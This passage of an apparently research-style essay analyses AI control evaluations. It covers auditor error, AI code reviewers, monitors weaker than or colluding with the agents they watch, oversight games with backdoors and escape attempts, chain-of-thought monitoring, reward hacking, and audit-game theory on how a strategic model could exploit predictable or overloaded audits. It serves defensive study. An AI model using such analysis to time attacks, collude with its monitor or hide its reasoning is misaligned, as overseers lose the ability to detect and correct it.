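The average review load nearly doubles as assumed reviewer success falls from 100% to 80%. At 80%, every case goes to a human in 311 of the 496 combinations, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. The increase varies by system. With a reliability target of 76%, the review load rises from 27.2% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.6% to 41.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

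The reviewer success rates are assumptions, since no one reviewed the cases. The analysis also gives reviewers the same success rate on every case, although the cases an agent is unsure about are probably harder for people too. The agents' mistakes were unintentional, so the percentages don't carry over to attacks. The trade-off does carry over, but the audit budget in a control evaluation is fixed, so worse auditors let more harm through instead of creating more work.

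Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still pass. At the 76% target, that rate is 69% for Claude Opus 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Control evaluations could include a similar figure. If a company needs to catch half of all attacks and its monitor flags 64% of them, its auditors have to recognise at least 78% of the attacks they check. The company could then test whether they do, and readers would know how much the result depended on the auditors' accuracy.

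### Do AI reviewers loosen the budget?

If AI systems could do the audits, a company might be able to check everything. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw into widely used software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The models could read the change and the surrounding code but received no hint about the flaw. Another AI model judged their answers and gave credit only for explaining the cause of the flaw. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, including 25 that a second AI judge disagreed with, and supported 46.

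The study also ran each model on a repaired version of every change. The last column shows the share of repaired versions in which the model still reported at least one problem.

| Model | Flaws found | Cost per change | Minutes per change | Repaired changes with a reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 | 97.4% |
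| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 | 75.8% |

The differences among the top four AI reviewers are not statistically significant, but their costs vary by a factor of eleven. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, a company could have all of its 1,000 weekly changes reviewed for $440. AI reviewers let a company audit far more changes on the same budget, if we count only the cost of reading code.

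AI reviewers loosen the audit budget much less if people have to follow up on what they report. Yang and colleagues did not measure false-alarm rates. The problems reported on repaired changes are not necessarily false alarms, because a repaired change may contain other flaws, and the instructions for most of the models encouraged them to report anything plausible. Still, if 85% of ordinary changes produced a report and a person spent 15 minutes on each, the company would need about 212 hours of human work a week, compared with 12.5 hours for an audit budget of 5%.

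The company could save time by following up only the first problem in each report, but it would miss many flaws, because the first problem Grok 4.6 listed was the real flaw in only about half of all changes. Auditors also could not rely on the file the AI reviewer named. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong fault. If the study had given credit for naming the right file, the models would have been credited with finding the flaw in about 75% of the repaired changes, where it no longer existed.

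Combining models catches more flaws, but fewer than it would if their misses were independent. Together, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 found 89.8% of the flaws, at a total cost of $8.79 per change. With independent misses, they would have found nearly 99%. Adding the other five models raised the total only to 91.3%, and all eight missed the remaining 23 flaws. A company that assumes independence when it combines its AI reviewers' detection rates will overestimate how many flaws they catch together.

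Spending more does not always help. Anthropic's security-review software raised the share of flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 found from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, but it cost about ten times the typical amount and more than tripled the number of reported problems. OpenAI's equivalent lowered GPT-5.6 sol's share from 55.8% to 47.5% and cost about five times as much.

These rates probably overstate how well AI reviewers would defend against a hostile model. The flaws were accidents that somebody later noticed, whereas a hostile model would try to hide its work. The better reviewers are also among the most capable models, which a company has the most reason to distrust. AISI warns that an untrusted auditor might collude with the model it checks.

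Heavy use of AI reviewers could also leave a company's staff unable to do the job unaided, as happened in the simulation to the organisation with the strongest checker. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from US rules for nuclear reactors, under which licensed operators have to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Auditors would similarly do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular unaided tests, and work under supervision for a while if they fell short.

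## What changes when the monitor is weaker than the model it watches?

A stronger monitor catches more attacks, but only if it reports the attacks it detects. Suppose a company with an audit budget of 5% can choose between two monitors. The older one has a d′ of 2, so it flags 64% of attacks, and the company is sure it is honest. The newer one has a d′ of 3 and would flag 91%, but it might deliberately clear the agent's attacks. If c is the chance that it deliberately clears an attack, its detection rate is 91% × (1 − c). The newer monitor is better only if c is below about 30%.

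That limit is harder to meet than it looks, because c is conditional on the agent scheming. Even if the company believes there is only a 1% chance that its newest model is scheming, c could be close to 100% for a copy of that model, because the copy probably shares any hostile goals the agent has. A model from another developer was trained differently, so its c may be much lower.

### Shared blind spots

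An honest monitor can miss an attack because it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a larger leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

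In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key and gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

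A company that replaces an old monitor with a frontier one may get a more skilled but less independent monitor. A weak monitor, however, might flag good code that it doesn't understand, which would use up the audit budget on honest work. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with judges, which underrate models more accurate than themselves because a judge cannot credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

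The pattern of a monitor's mistakes can matter more than their number. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used monitors during training to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and purely random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors have a pattern that the model can learn during training.

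### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Many models play both roles against each other, and the researchers record how often each Guard beats each Houdini. They then give every model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

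P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins one game in 11, or about 9%. The Guard wins 24% of games when the gap is 200 points and 1% when it is 800.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To connect them with general capability, the researchers use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that the connection has three parts:

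- Below some minimum capability, g₁, a model can't really play the game. Its game rating stays on a lower plateau, E₁, however much its capability varies.
- Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line. A model with general capability g has a game rating of E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α is the slope.
- Above g₂, a model already plays as well as the game allows, and its rating stays on an upper plateau. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and making one of them cleverer changes nothing.

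Engels and colleagues tested this on a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. The ratings were flat at first, then rose with capability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit the pattern, possibly because Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what people like rather than how capable a model is.

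The slope determines how much a gap in general capability matters. Suppose the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings when their general capability is equal, and both have a slope α of 0.5. If the Houdini is then 400 points ahead in general capability, it is only 200 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time instead of the 9% it would win with a slope of 1. In practice the two roles have different lines, since one may be easier than the other or benefit more from extra capability.

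### Four games and a 400-point gap

A company could also try to close the gap in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the game is evenly balanced and the slopes are 1, splitting a 400-point gap into two stages lowers the Guard's chance of success from 9% to 6%, because it has only a 24% chance at each stage. But if the Guard's role is easier by 400 points, splitting the gap raises its chance from 50% to 58%, because it is 200 points ahead at each stage.

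Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games and calculated the best number of stages for each. The last column of the table gives the chance that oversight succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general capability.

| Game | What the Guard does | Houdini's skill as capability rises | Guard's skill as capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
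| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion and votes | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks a side after two models argue | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

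The 9.4% for Wargames is close to the 9% from the plain Elo formula only by coincidence, since the formula used a 400-point gap in game ratings and the table uses a gap in general capability. The figure for Debate looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

The task matters so much because capability helps the Guard and the Houdini by different amounts. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis did no better, so a company that improved its Guard would catch more even if the models it watched improved just as quickly. In Backdoor Code, the Guard would catch less if both improved at the same rate.

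Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a control evaluation of a coding agent, and its result is less alarming than the 10.0% looks. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from less capable models. Even the strongest Houdinis won barely half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% seems to depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the models tested.

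The games leave out much of what makes real oversight difficult. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and many would have been obvious to a person. A real attack could involve several files. Debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. In Wargames, a model describes what it would do to escape, which is easier than doing it. All the Houdinis were hostile because they were instructed to be. The results also aren't tied to an audit budget, so they can't be used as a detection rate.

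### When capability explains little

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied a task on which a monitor's general capability seemed to make little difference. In the task, an assistant serves several customers from one system. When a customer asks for their own data, such as their delivery address, the monitor has to decide whether the assistant's answer came from another customer's record.

Xu controlled how easy the leaks were to see. Some leaked values were just as plausible as the right ones, so a monitor that read a single conversation could only guess. Others were the wrong kind of value altogether, such as a blood type in place of an address. If V is the share of leaks with the wrong kind of value, then for any monitor that reads one conversation

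best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½V

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor catches and the share of clean answers it lets through. Guessing scores 50%. When every leak had the wrong kind of value, a 20-line program that checked for this scored 100%. Nine AI models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%.

The nine models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu found no link between their capability and how far they fell short (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). But with only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so Xu could easily have missed a moderate effect. All nine are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

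Xu added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. This raised average balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven models that took both versions of the test. The extra sentence made no difference when no leak was visible, as the formula predicts. The remaining shortfall of 16.2 points from 100% is unexplained, and lack of capability could account for some of it.

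For leaks that a single conversation can't reveal, monitors needed something to compare the answer with and a rule for comparing them.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the same request, with another customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value from the customer's record (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

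In the top row, monitors given the rule had to infer the second run without seeing it. In the bottom row, all six models got every case right when given both the correct value and the rule.

The rule helps only with what it covers. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested value across two runs, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared the whole response, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses. These leaks were also system faults that nobody was trying to hide. A company can tell its monitor to look for attacks the company has thought of, but a hostile model may try something else.

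### What a monitor's strength consists of

A monitor's sensitivity depends on its instructions and the information it has, as well as on the underlying model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on agents that followed malicious instructions planted in material such as emails. It reports AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a harmful run higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99, while those that judged the content coming into the conversation reached 0.52. If scores follow bell curves, then at an audit budget of 5% the first kind would catch about 95% of attacks and the second about 6%. The attackers in this study were outsiders misusing the agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over to scheming.

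Capability does help when other things are equal. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave two monitors identical records of an agent that matched orders with delivery records and could inflate its own completion score. One monitor, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the agent, had an AUC of 0.64. The other, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was much better at the agent's task and had an AUC of 0.80. If scores follow bell curves, these AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 0.5 and 1.2, or detection rates of 13% and 32% at a 5% budget. These rates are for telling exploits apart from honest failures, which are the hardest honest work to clear of suspicion. The records included only 14 attempts to exploit the score, so the uncertainty ranges for the AUCs overlap (0.53 to 0.77 and 0.66 to 0.93).

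Changing the Llama monitor's instructions mostly changed how readily it flagged things. With one set, it caught four of the 14 exploits and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With another, it caught 13 exploits but flagged 20 honest failures. Its AUC rose only from 0.64 to 0.70. A simple two-rule program caught all 14 exploits and flagged one honest failure.

Gemini, the more capable monitor, flagged none of 25 new runs containing an exploit that neither the rules nor the instructions named, although it usually described correctly what the agent had done. The weaker Llama monitor flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. A company that looked only at the detection rate would wrongly conclude that Llama understood the exploit.

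In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight monitors check 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Without the correct answers, the monitors' balanced accuracy ranged from 52.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 84.4% for Fable 5. When the researchers supplied the correct answers, weaker monitors flagged solutions with wrong answers almost as often as stronger ones did. Qwen3-32B, whose balanced accuracy was 52.8% without the correct answers, flagged 96.2% of these solutions, compared with 98.8% for Fable 5.

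Reference answers didn't help monitors find faulty reasoning in 24 solutions that had reached the right answer anyway. Sabotaged work may also have an acceptable result and a flaw in how the model got there. Monitors did worse with a false reference answer than with none. When the researchers told them that wrong answers were correct, the share of those solutions that Fable 5 flagged fell from 83% to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84% to 27%.

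Taken with Xu's results, this suggests that capability matters most when the monitor has to work out for itself what good work looks like. A much weaker model may do nearly as well if it can compare the work with something reliable. Most code has no such reference. A company can check that a program passes its tests, but hidden flaws are dangerous because programs that contain them still pass.

### How much computing helps

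A company can devote more compute to monitoring by using a larger monitor. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compared how well monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters detected reward hacking in maths problems. Larger monitors did better in every setting, but the largest did only slightly better than the middle one despite being five times its size. Reward hacking was harder to detect in more capable models.

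The monitor can also do more work before it decides. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors on agents that might follow planted instructions and compared their scores with a ceiling set by how far the agent had already decided. Weak monitors scored 0.09 to 0.28 below the ceiling, and strong ones 0.03 to 0.17 below. When the researchers asked one weak monitor to predict the agent's next action before judging it, its shortfall on banking tasks fell from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11, so more than half of that shortfall came from how the monitor did the task.

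Thinking can't supply information that the monitor doesn't have. When Xu asked monitors to imagine a second run, the value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Running the request again was much more useful. Monitors that compared the requested value across two runs reached a balanced accuracy of 88.4%. This rose to 99.3% with four runs and 99.8% with eight, so going beyond four added little.

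### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitors usually do better when they can read it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors detected much less when they saw only the final answers and actions of some small experimental models. In several examples, only the reasoning explained what had influenced the answer.

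The benefit depends on how much of the reasoning the monitor reads. In one set of tasks in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, strong monitors scored 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 tokens (word fragments). In the banking tasks, monitors scored 0.56 to 0.62 after 512 tokens, and the strong ones needed 1,024 to reach 0.81 or 0.82. A company that wants to stop an agent before it acts may therefore have to let it reason for some time first.

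The reasoning of leading models seems fairly easy to follow for now. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) rated whether a person could understand a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly. The researchers add that their method measures models' default behavior and can't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

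A model's reasoning can also become uninformative even when no one has trained it to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with faulty rewards, such as a reward for exceeding a word limit set in the instructions. After training, the models did what the faulty reward encouraged in 87% of cases on average. A monitor that read the question and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases, largely because the reasoning still discussed the task as the instructions described it. Some answers were three times the permitted length even though the reasoning was about staying within the limit.

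The monitor in this study did not see the answers. If it had, it could have counted the words. A company that lets its monitor read the model's reasoning should have it read the actions too, and should be wary of clearing an action because the reasoning looks innocent. Yan and Hewitt partly restored the link between reasoning and actions by adding a description of the reward to the model's instructions during training. This improved monitoring scores by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

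However, giving a monitor more to read doesn't always help. When Kezendirane added a structured summary of what each action had changed, the Llama monitor caught 13 exploits instead of 10 but flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. With the same instructions, Gemini caught 6 exploits instead of 10. Kezendirane also cites a study by Martin and Roger (2026) in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

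### When the convention misleads

Testing with a weak monitor is conservative only if the company will use a stronger one in practice. If the company relies on the weak monitor, the test is realistic in this respect.

The convention is too pessimistic when a company could use a stronger monitor without much risk of collusion, such as one from another developer. It is also too pessimistic if testers withhold help that the company would give the monitor, such as a reliable reference, a second run or the agent's reasoning. In Xu's experiment, that kind of help mattered far more than any difference between the models. On tasks like Debate and Wargames, where the attacker gains little from extra capability, testers can learn little from a weak monitor about how a better one would do.

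A test result is too optimistic when the capability gap between the monitor and the agent is smaller in the test than in deployment. A company may keep the same trusted monitor for a year while it upgrades the agent several times. If the agent's lead in a game like those of Engels and colleagues grew from 200 points to 400, the monitor's chance of winning would fall from 24% to 9%. A test can also overstate how well a weak monitor performs if the monitor's instructions name the attacks that the red team then uses. To check for this, testers could hold back one kind of attack until the monitor's instructions are final and report the detection rate for that attack separately.

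An older model from the agent's own developer is often the easiest monitor for a company to trust, but it is likely to share some of the agent's blind spots. If the red team's attacks come from a different model or from people, those attacks may not exploit the shared blind spots, and the monitor will then look better than it would against the agent itself.

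## How does a strategic opponent respond to limited auditing?

A detection rate holds only for the attacks used to measure it, and an opponent that knows how a company chooses its audits may attack differently. Suppose a company audits 90% of changes to its payment code and 10% of changes to everything else. If a red team splits its attacks equally between the two, auditors who recognise every attack they review will catch half of them. An opponent that knows the policy and cares only about getting an attack through will attack only the other code, where the same auditors with the same budget will catch 10% of its attacks.

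### Inspection games

Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s while working on arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The field has since spread to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

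*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes Dresher's game, in which a smuggler may act on one of several days and a customs inspector can inspect on only some of them. The smuggler knows how many inspections the inspector has and sees each one happen. The inspector scores 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler gets through, and a value in between, such as ½, if the smuggler never tries.

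With two days and one inspection, suppose the inspector inspects on the first day with probability x. If the smuggler acts that day, the inspector's expected score is x. If the smuggler waits, there are two possibilities. Either the inspection is gone, so the smuggler acts freely on the second day and the inspector scores 0, or the inspector still has it, so the smuggler stays at home and the inspector scores ½. Waiting therefore gives the inspector (1 − x)/2 on average. The smuggler will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two equal:

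x = (1 − x)/2, so x = 1/3

The inspector should inspect on the first day only a third of the time, because an unused inspection deters the smuggler on the second day. An inspector who always inspected on the first day would score zero. Similarly, a company that uses up its weekly audits by Wednesday has no protection for the rest of the week if the agent can tell that none are left. The company should hold some audits back and keep the remaining number secret.

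*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an opponent who may commit several violations of different values, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material that ends with enough for a bomb. The game ends when the inspector detects a violation. Von Stengel proved that the inspector's best schedule does not depend on the number or value of the violations the opponent plans, so the inspector can follow it without knowing whether earlier violations succeeded.

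For example, suppose there are ten periods and two inspections, and the penalty for a violation equals the reward for getting away with it. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 10/56, or about 18%, whether the other side plans one violation or eight. However, the inspector's expected loss, net of penalties, rises from 0.64 times the value of one violation when one is planned to 2.14 times when eight are planned.

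### Dividing audits between two targets

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies similar reasoning to organisations that audit their own staff, such as a hospital checking whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The defender chooses how likely each possible target is to be audited, and the adversary then attacks the target from which it expects to gain the most.

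The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a policy first and the adversary makes its best response. The defender's policy has to be the one that leaves the defender best off once the adversary has responded:

defender's policy = the p that maximises U(p, a(p))

Here p is the list of audit probabilities, a(p) is the adversary's best response to them, and U is the defender's payoff. The adversary knows the probabilities but not which targets the defender will audit. Blocki and colleagues argue that this assumption suits auditing because an insider can often learn the policy by watching, and a good policy shouldn't depend on secrecy.

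Suppose a company has two targets, and would lose 3 from an undetected attack on the first and 1 from an undetected attack on the second. The opponent gains whatever the company loses, and auditors recognise every attack they check. If the company has one audit and is equally likely to use it on either target, the opponent can expect to gain 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from attacking the first and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from attacking the second. It therefore attacks the first, and the company's expected loss is 1.5.

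The company can do better by moving audits to the first target until the opponent has no preference between them. If it audits the first with probability p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₁, this happens when

3(1 − p₁) = 1 × p₁, so p₁ = 0.75

The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever target the opponent attacks, half the loss from an equal split. The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets. Half an audit means a 50% chance of doing one.

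| Audits available | Expected loss with an equal split | Best audit probabilities (first, second) | Expected loss with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5, 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.875, 0.625 | 0.375 |

Extra auditing helps less once the budget passes two-thirds of an audit. Up to that point, the company should use the whole budget on the first target, where every 0.1 of an audit reduces the expected loss by 0.3. Beyond it, the opponent would switch to the second target if the company audited only the first, so the company has to protect both, and every 0.1 of an audit reduces the loss by only 0.075. One audit split optimally between the targets gives the same expected loss as one and a half split equally.

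The detection rate is a poor guide to how well this policy works. With one audit and the best split, auditors catch 75% of attacks on the first target and 25% of attacks on the second, so the measured rate can fall anywhere between 25% and 75%, depending on how the red team divides its attacks. The expected loss is 0.75 in every case. If the company always audited the first target instead, a red team that attacked only that target would record a detection rate of 100%, but a real opponent would attack the second and cause a loss of 1.

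Some auditors can check only some kinds of work. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several audits with such restrictions. If half of the company's one audit belongs to a specialist who can check only the second target, the company can audit the first target with a probability of at most 0.5. The expected loss goes back up to 1.5, the same as if the company had only half an audit.

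The best split also changes if auditors miss some of the attacks they check. If they recognise 75% of them, the company should audit the first target with a probability of about 0.92, and its expected loss rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The best split also depends on how detection improves with time spent on a target. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an inspector watching two countries. The inspector should spread the effort over both if each extra hour adds less than the last, but should pick one at random and concentrate on it if each extra hour adds more, as when a quick look reveals almost nothing.

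### The deterrence threshold

An opponent may also decide not to attack. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. Blocki and colleagues model the option of not attacking by adding a dummy target that stands for doing nothing.

Suppose an opponent gains G from an undetected act and loses L if auditors catch it, both compared with behaving honestly. If they catch it with probability p, its expected payoff from acting is

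(1 − p)G − pL

Behaving honestly gives it 0, so it prefers honesty when this expression is negative. Rearranging gives the deterrence threshold:

p > G / (G + L)

If the opponent would lose as much as it would gain, auditors have to catch more than half of its attacks to deter it. The threshold falls to 10% if it would lose nine times as much, and to 1% if it would lose 99 times as much. The probability p must account for auditors' mistakes. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 64% of attacks and auditors recognise 75% of those, so p is 48%, which deters the opponent only if L is more than about 1.08 times G.

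In the two-target example, suppose the opponent also loses 1 whenever auditors catch it. The thresholds are 3/4 for the first target and 1/2 for the second, so just over 1.25 audits would deter it from attacking either. If it loses 9 instead, the thresholds fall to 1/4 and 1/10, and just over 0.35 of an audit is enough. One audit is enough if it loses more than about 1.73.

Greater losses for the opponent can therefore replace auditing, but imposing them may also hurt the defender. In *Audit Games*, the defender chooses the severity of the punishment and loses more when it is harsher, because heavy fines can, for example, make a hospital an unpleasant and less productive place to work. Withdrawing an agent at the first discovery also hurts the defender, especially if the agent was honest.

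Behaviour can change abruptly at the threshold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which half of a population is entitled to a payment of 1 and the other half to a payment of 2. People entitled to 1 can claim 2, but they pay a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. Compared with being honest, they gain 1 by lying if they aren't audited and lose 3 if they are, so the threshold is an audit rate of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. When the rate rises from just below 25% to just above it, everyone entitled to 1 switches from lying to being honest, and the payer's average benefit per person rises from about 0.25 to almost 1.88.

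### Why a red team cannot show deterrence

A control evaluation would show almost no change at the threshold, the detection rate above which attacking is no longer worthwhile for the model. Suppose a model gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 4 if auditors catch it, so its threshold is 20%. If the company raises its detection rate from 19% to 21%, the model would go from attacking at every opportunity to never attacking, but a red team that always attacks would report only that the share of attacks getting through had fallen from 81% to 79%.

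The red team's figure is still correct as a conditional probability, but it is misleading if someone also assumes that the model attacks whenever it can. That assumption may greatly overstate how often attacks occur, because the safeguards that catch attacks may also discourage them.

Deterrence can also make the conditional figure too low. Suppose auditors catch 80% of attacks on half of an agent's tasks and 20% on the other half. A red team that attacks every task succeeds undetected half the time. A model that would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding attacks only when its chance of being caught is below 50%. It therefore attacks only the less protected tasks and succeeds 80% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the red team achieves 50 undetected successes and the model achieves 40, so the test overstates the total harm even though it understates how likely each attack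 is to succeed.

None of this helps against a model that is indifferent to being caught. Its L is zero, so the threshold is 100%, and it attacks whenever there is any chance of success. If a model does care, L depends on what it expects to lose. Withdrawal from use would take away its future opportunities, but it has few of these left if it expects the company to replace it next month anyway. A company therefore can't assume that announcing a penalty will deter a model.

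### Uncertain workloads and several adversaries

In the two-target example, the company knows how much work each audit has to cover. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies a hospital system whose auditors don't know this. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened patients' records about 1.8 million times each workday, which set off more than 30,000 alerts. Nearly all came from honest work, and the number of alerts of each type varied from day to day.

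Daily variation in the number of alerts from honest work affects the detection rate. Suppose auditors can check ten alerts of one type each day, and honest work sets off 50 on a quiet day and 150 on a busy one. An attack that sets off one more alert has about a 20% chance of being audited on a quiet day and about a 7% chance on a busy one. If both kinds of day are equally common and the attacker can't tell them apart, the average chance is about 13%. If the attacker can tell them apart, it can wait for a busy day, so the company should plan for 7%.

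Yan and colleagues let the auditor choose a random order for working through the types of alert, with a cap on the number of audits for each type. Many employees might attack, and each responds to the policy separately. In a small simulation with five attackers and an average of 19 honest alerts, the auditor's loss fell from 12.3 with two audits to 7.7 with four and 3.3 with six. With eight, it was slightly below zero, so the attackers together lost more than they gained. Going from 18 to 20 audits reduced the loss by only 0.7.

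They then used 28 workdays of the hospital's own logs, which averaged about 420 alerts a day across seven types. A budget of 90 audits was enough to deter every attacker while covering less than a quarter of the alerts. That share depends heavily on the gains and penalties, which the researchers chose for illustration, so a software company can't assume that auditing a quarter of flagged changes would deter its agents. The comparison between policies is more useful. Auditing alert types in order of damage, starting with the most damaging, did very badly because attackers could predict which alerts the auditor would never reach.

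A company that audits only the changes with the highest suspicion scores also follows a predictable rule. It could reserve part of its budget for random audits. With a monitor d′ of 2 and an audit budget of 5% of changes, choosing a fifth of the audits at random lowers the detection rate from 64% to about 60%, but gives every change at least a 1% chance of being audited. A 1% chance alone would deter only an opponent with about a hundred times as much to lose as to gain.

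A fixed number of audits creates another problem when several adversaries respond at once. In an example from Das and colleagues, 500 of 1,000 people are entitled to a payment of 2, and the payer can audit 200 claims. If everyone is honest, the payer checks 200 of the 500 claims for 2, or 40%, and no one gains by lying. If everyone claims 2, the 200 audits cover only 20% of claims, and the liars have no reason to stop. Both situations are equilibria, meaning nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone.

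Das and colleagues design policies for the equilibrium that leaves the auditor worst off. They prove that when the budget is too small, no policy can prevent an equilibrium in which everyone claims the highest payment. In this example, 250 audits or fewer is too small. Just over 125 would keep people honest if they started out honest, so protecting against the worst equilibrium takes twice as many audits. With more than 250 audits, the payer can rule out mass lying by adapting its audits to the claims it receives.

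This problem could affect a company that runs many copies of one agent but can do only a fixed number of audits. If all the copies attack together, each is less likely to be audited than if it attacked alone. Copies of one model may well make the same choice, so the company should not assume that attacks will come one at a time. But the company could withdraw every copy after catching one, which would make each attack riskier for all of them. The model from Das and colleagues, by contrast, penalises only the individual who lied.

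### When payoffs or policies are uncertain

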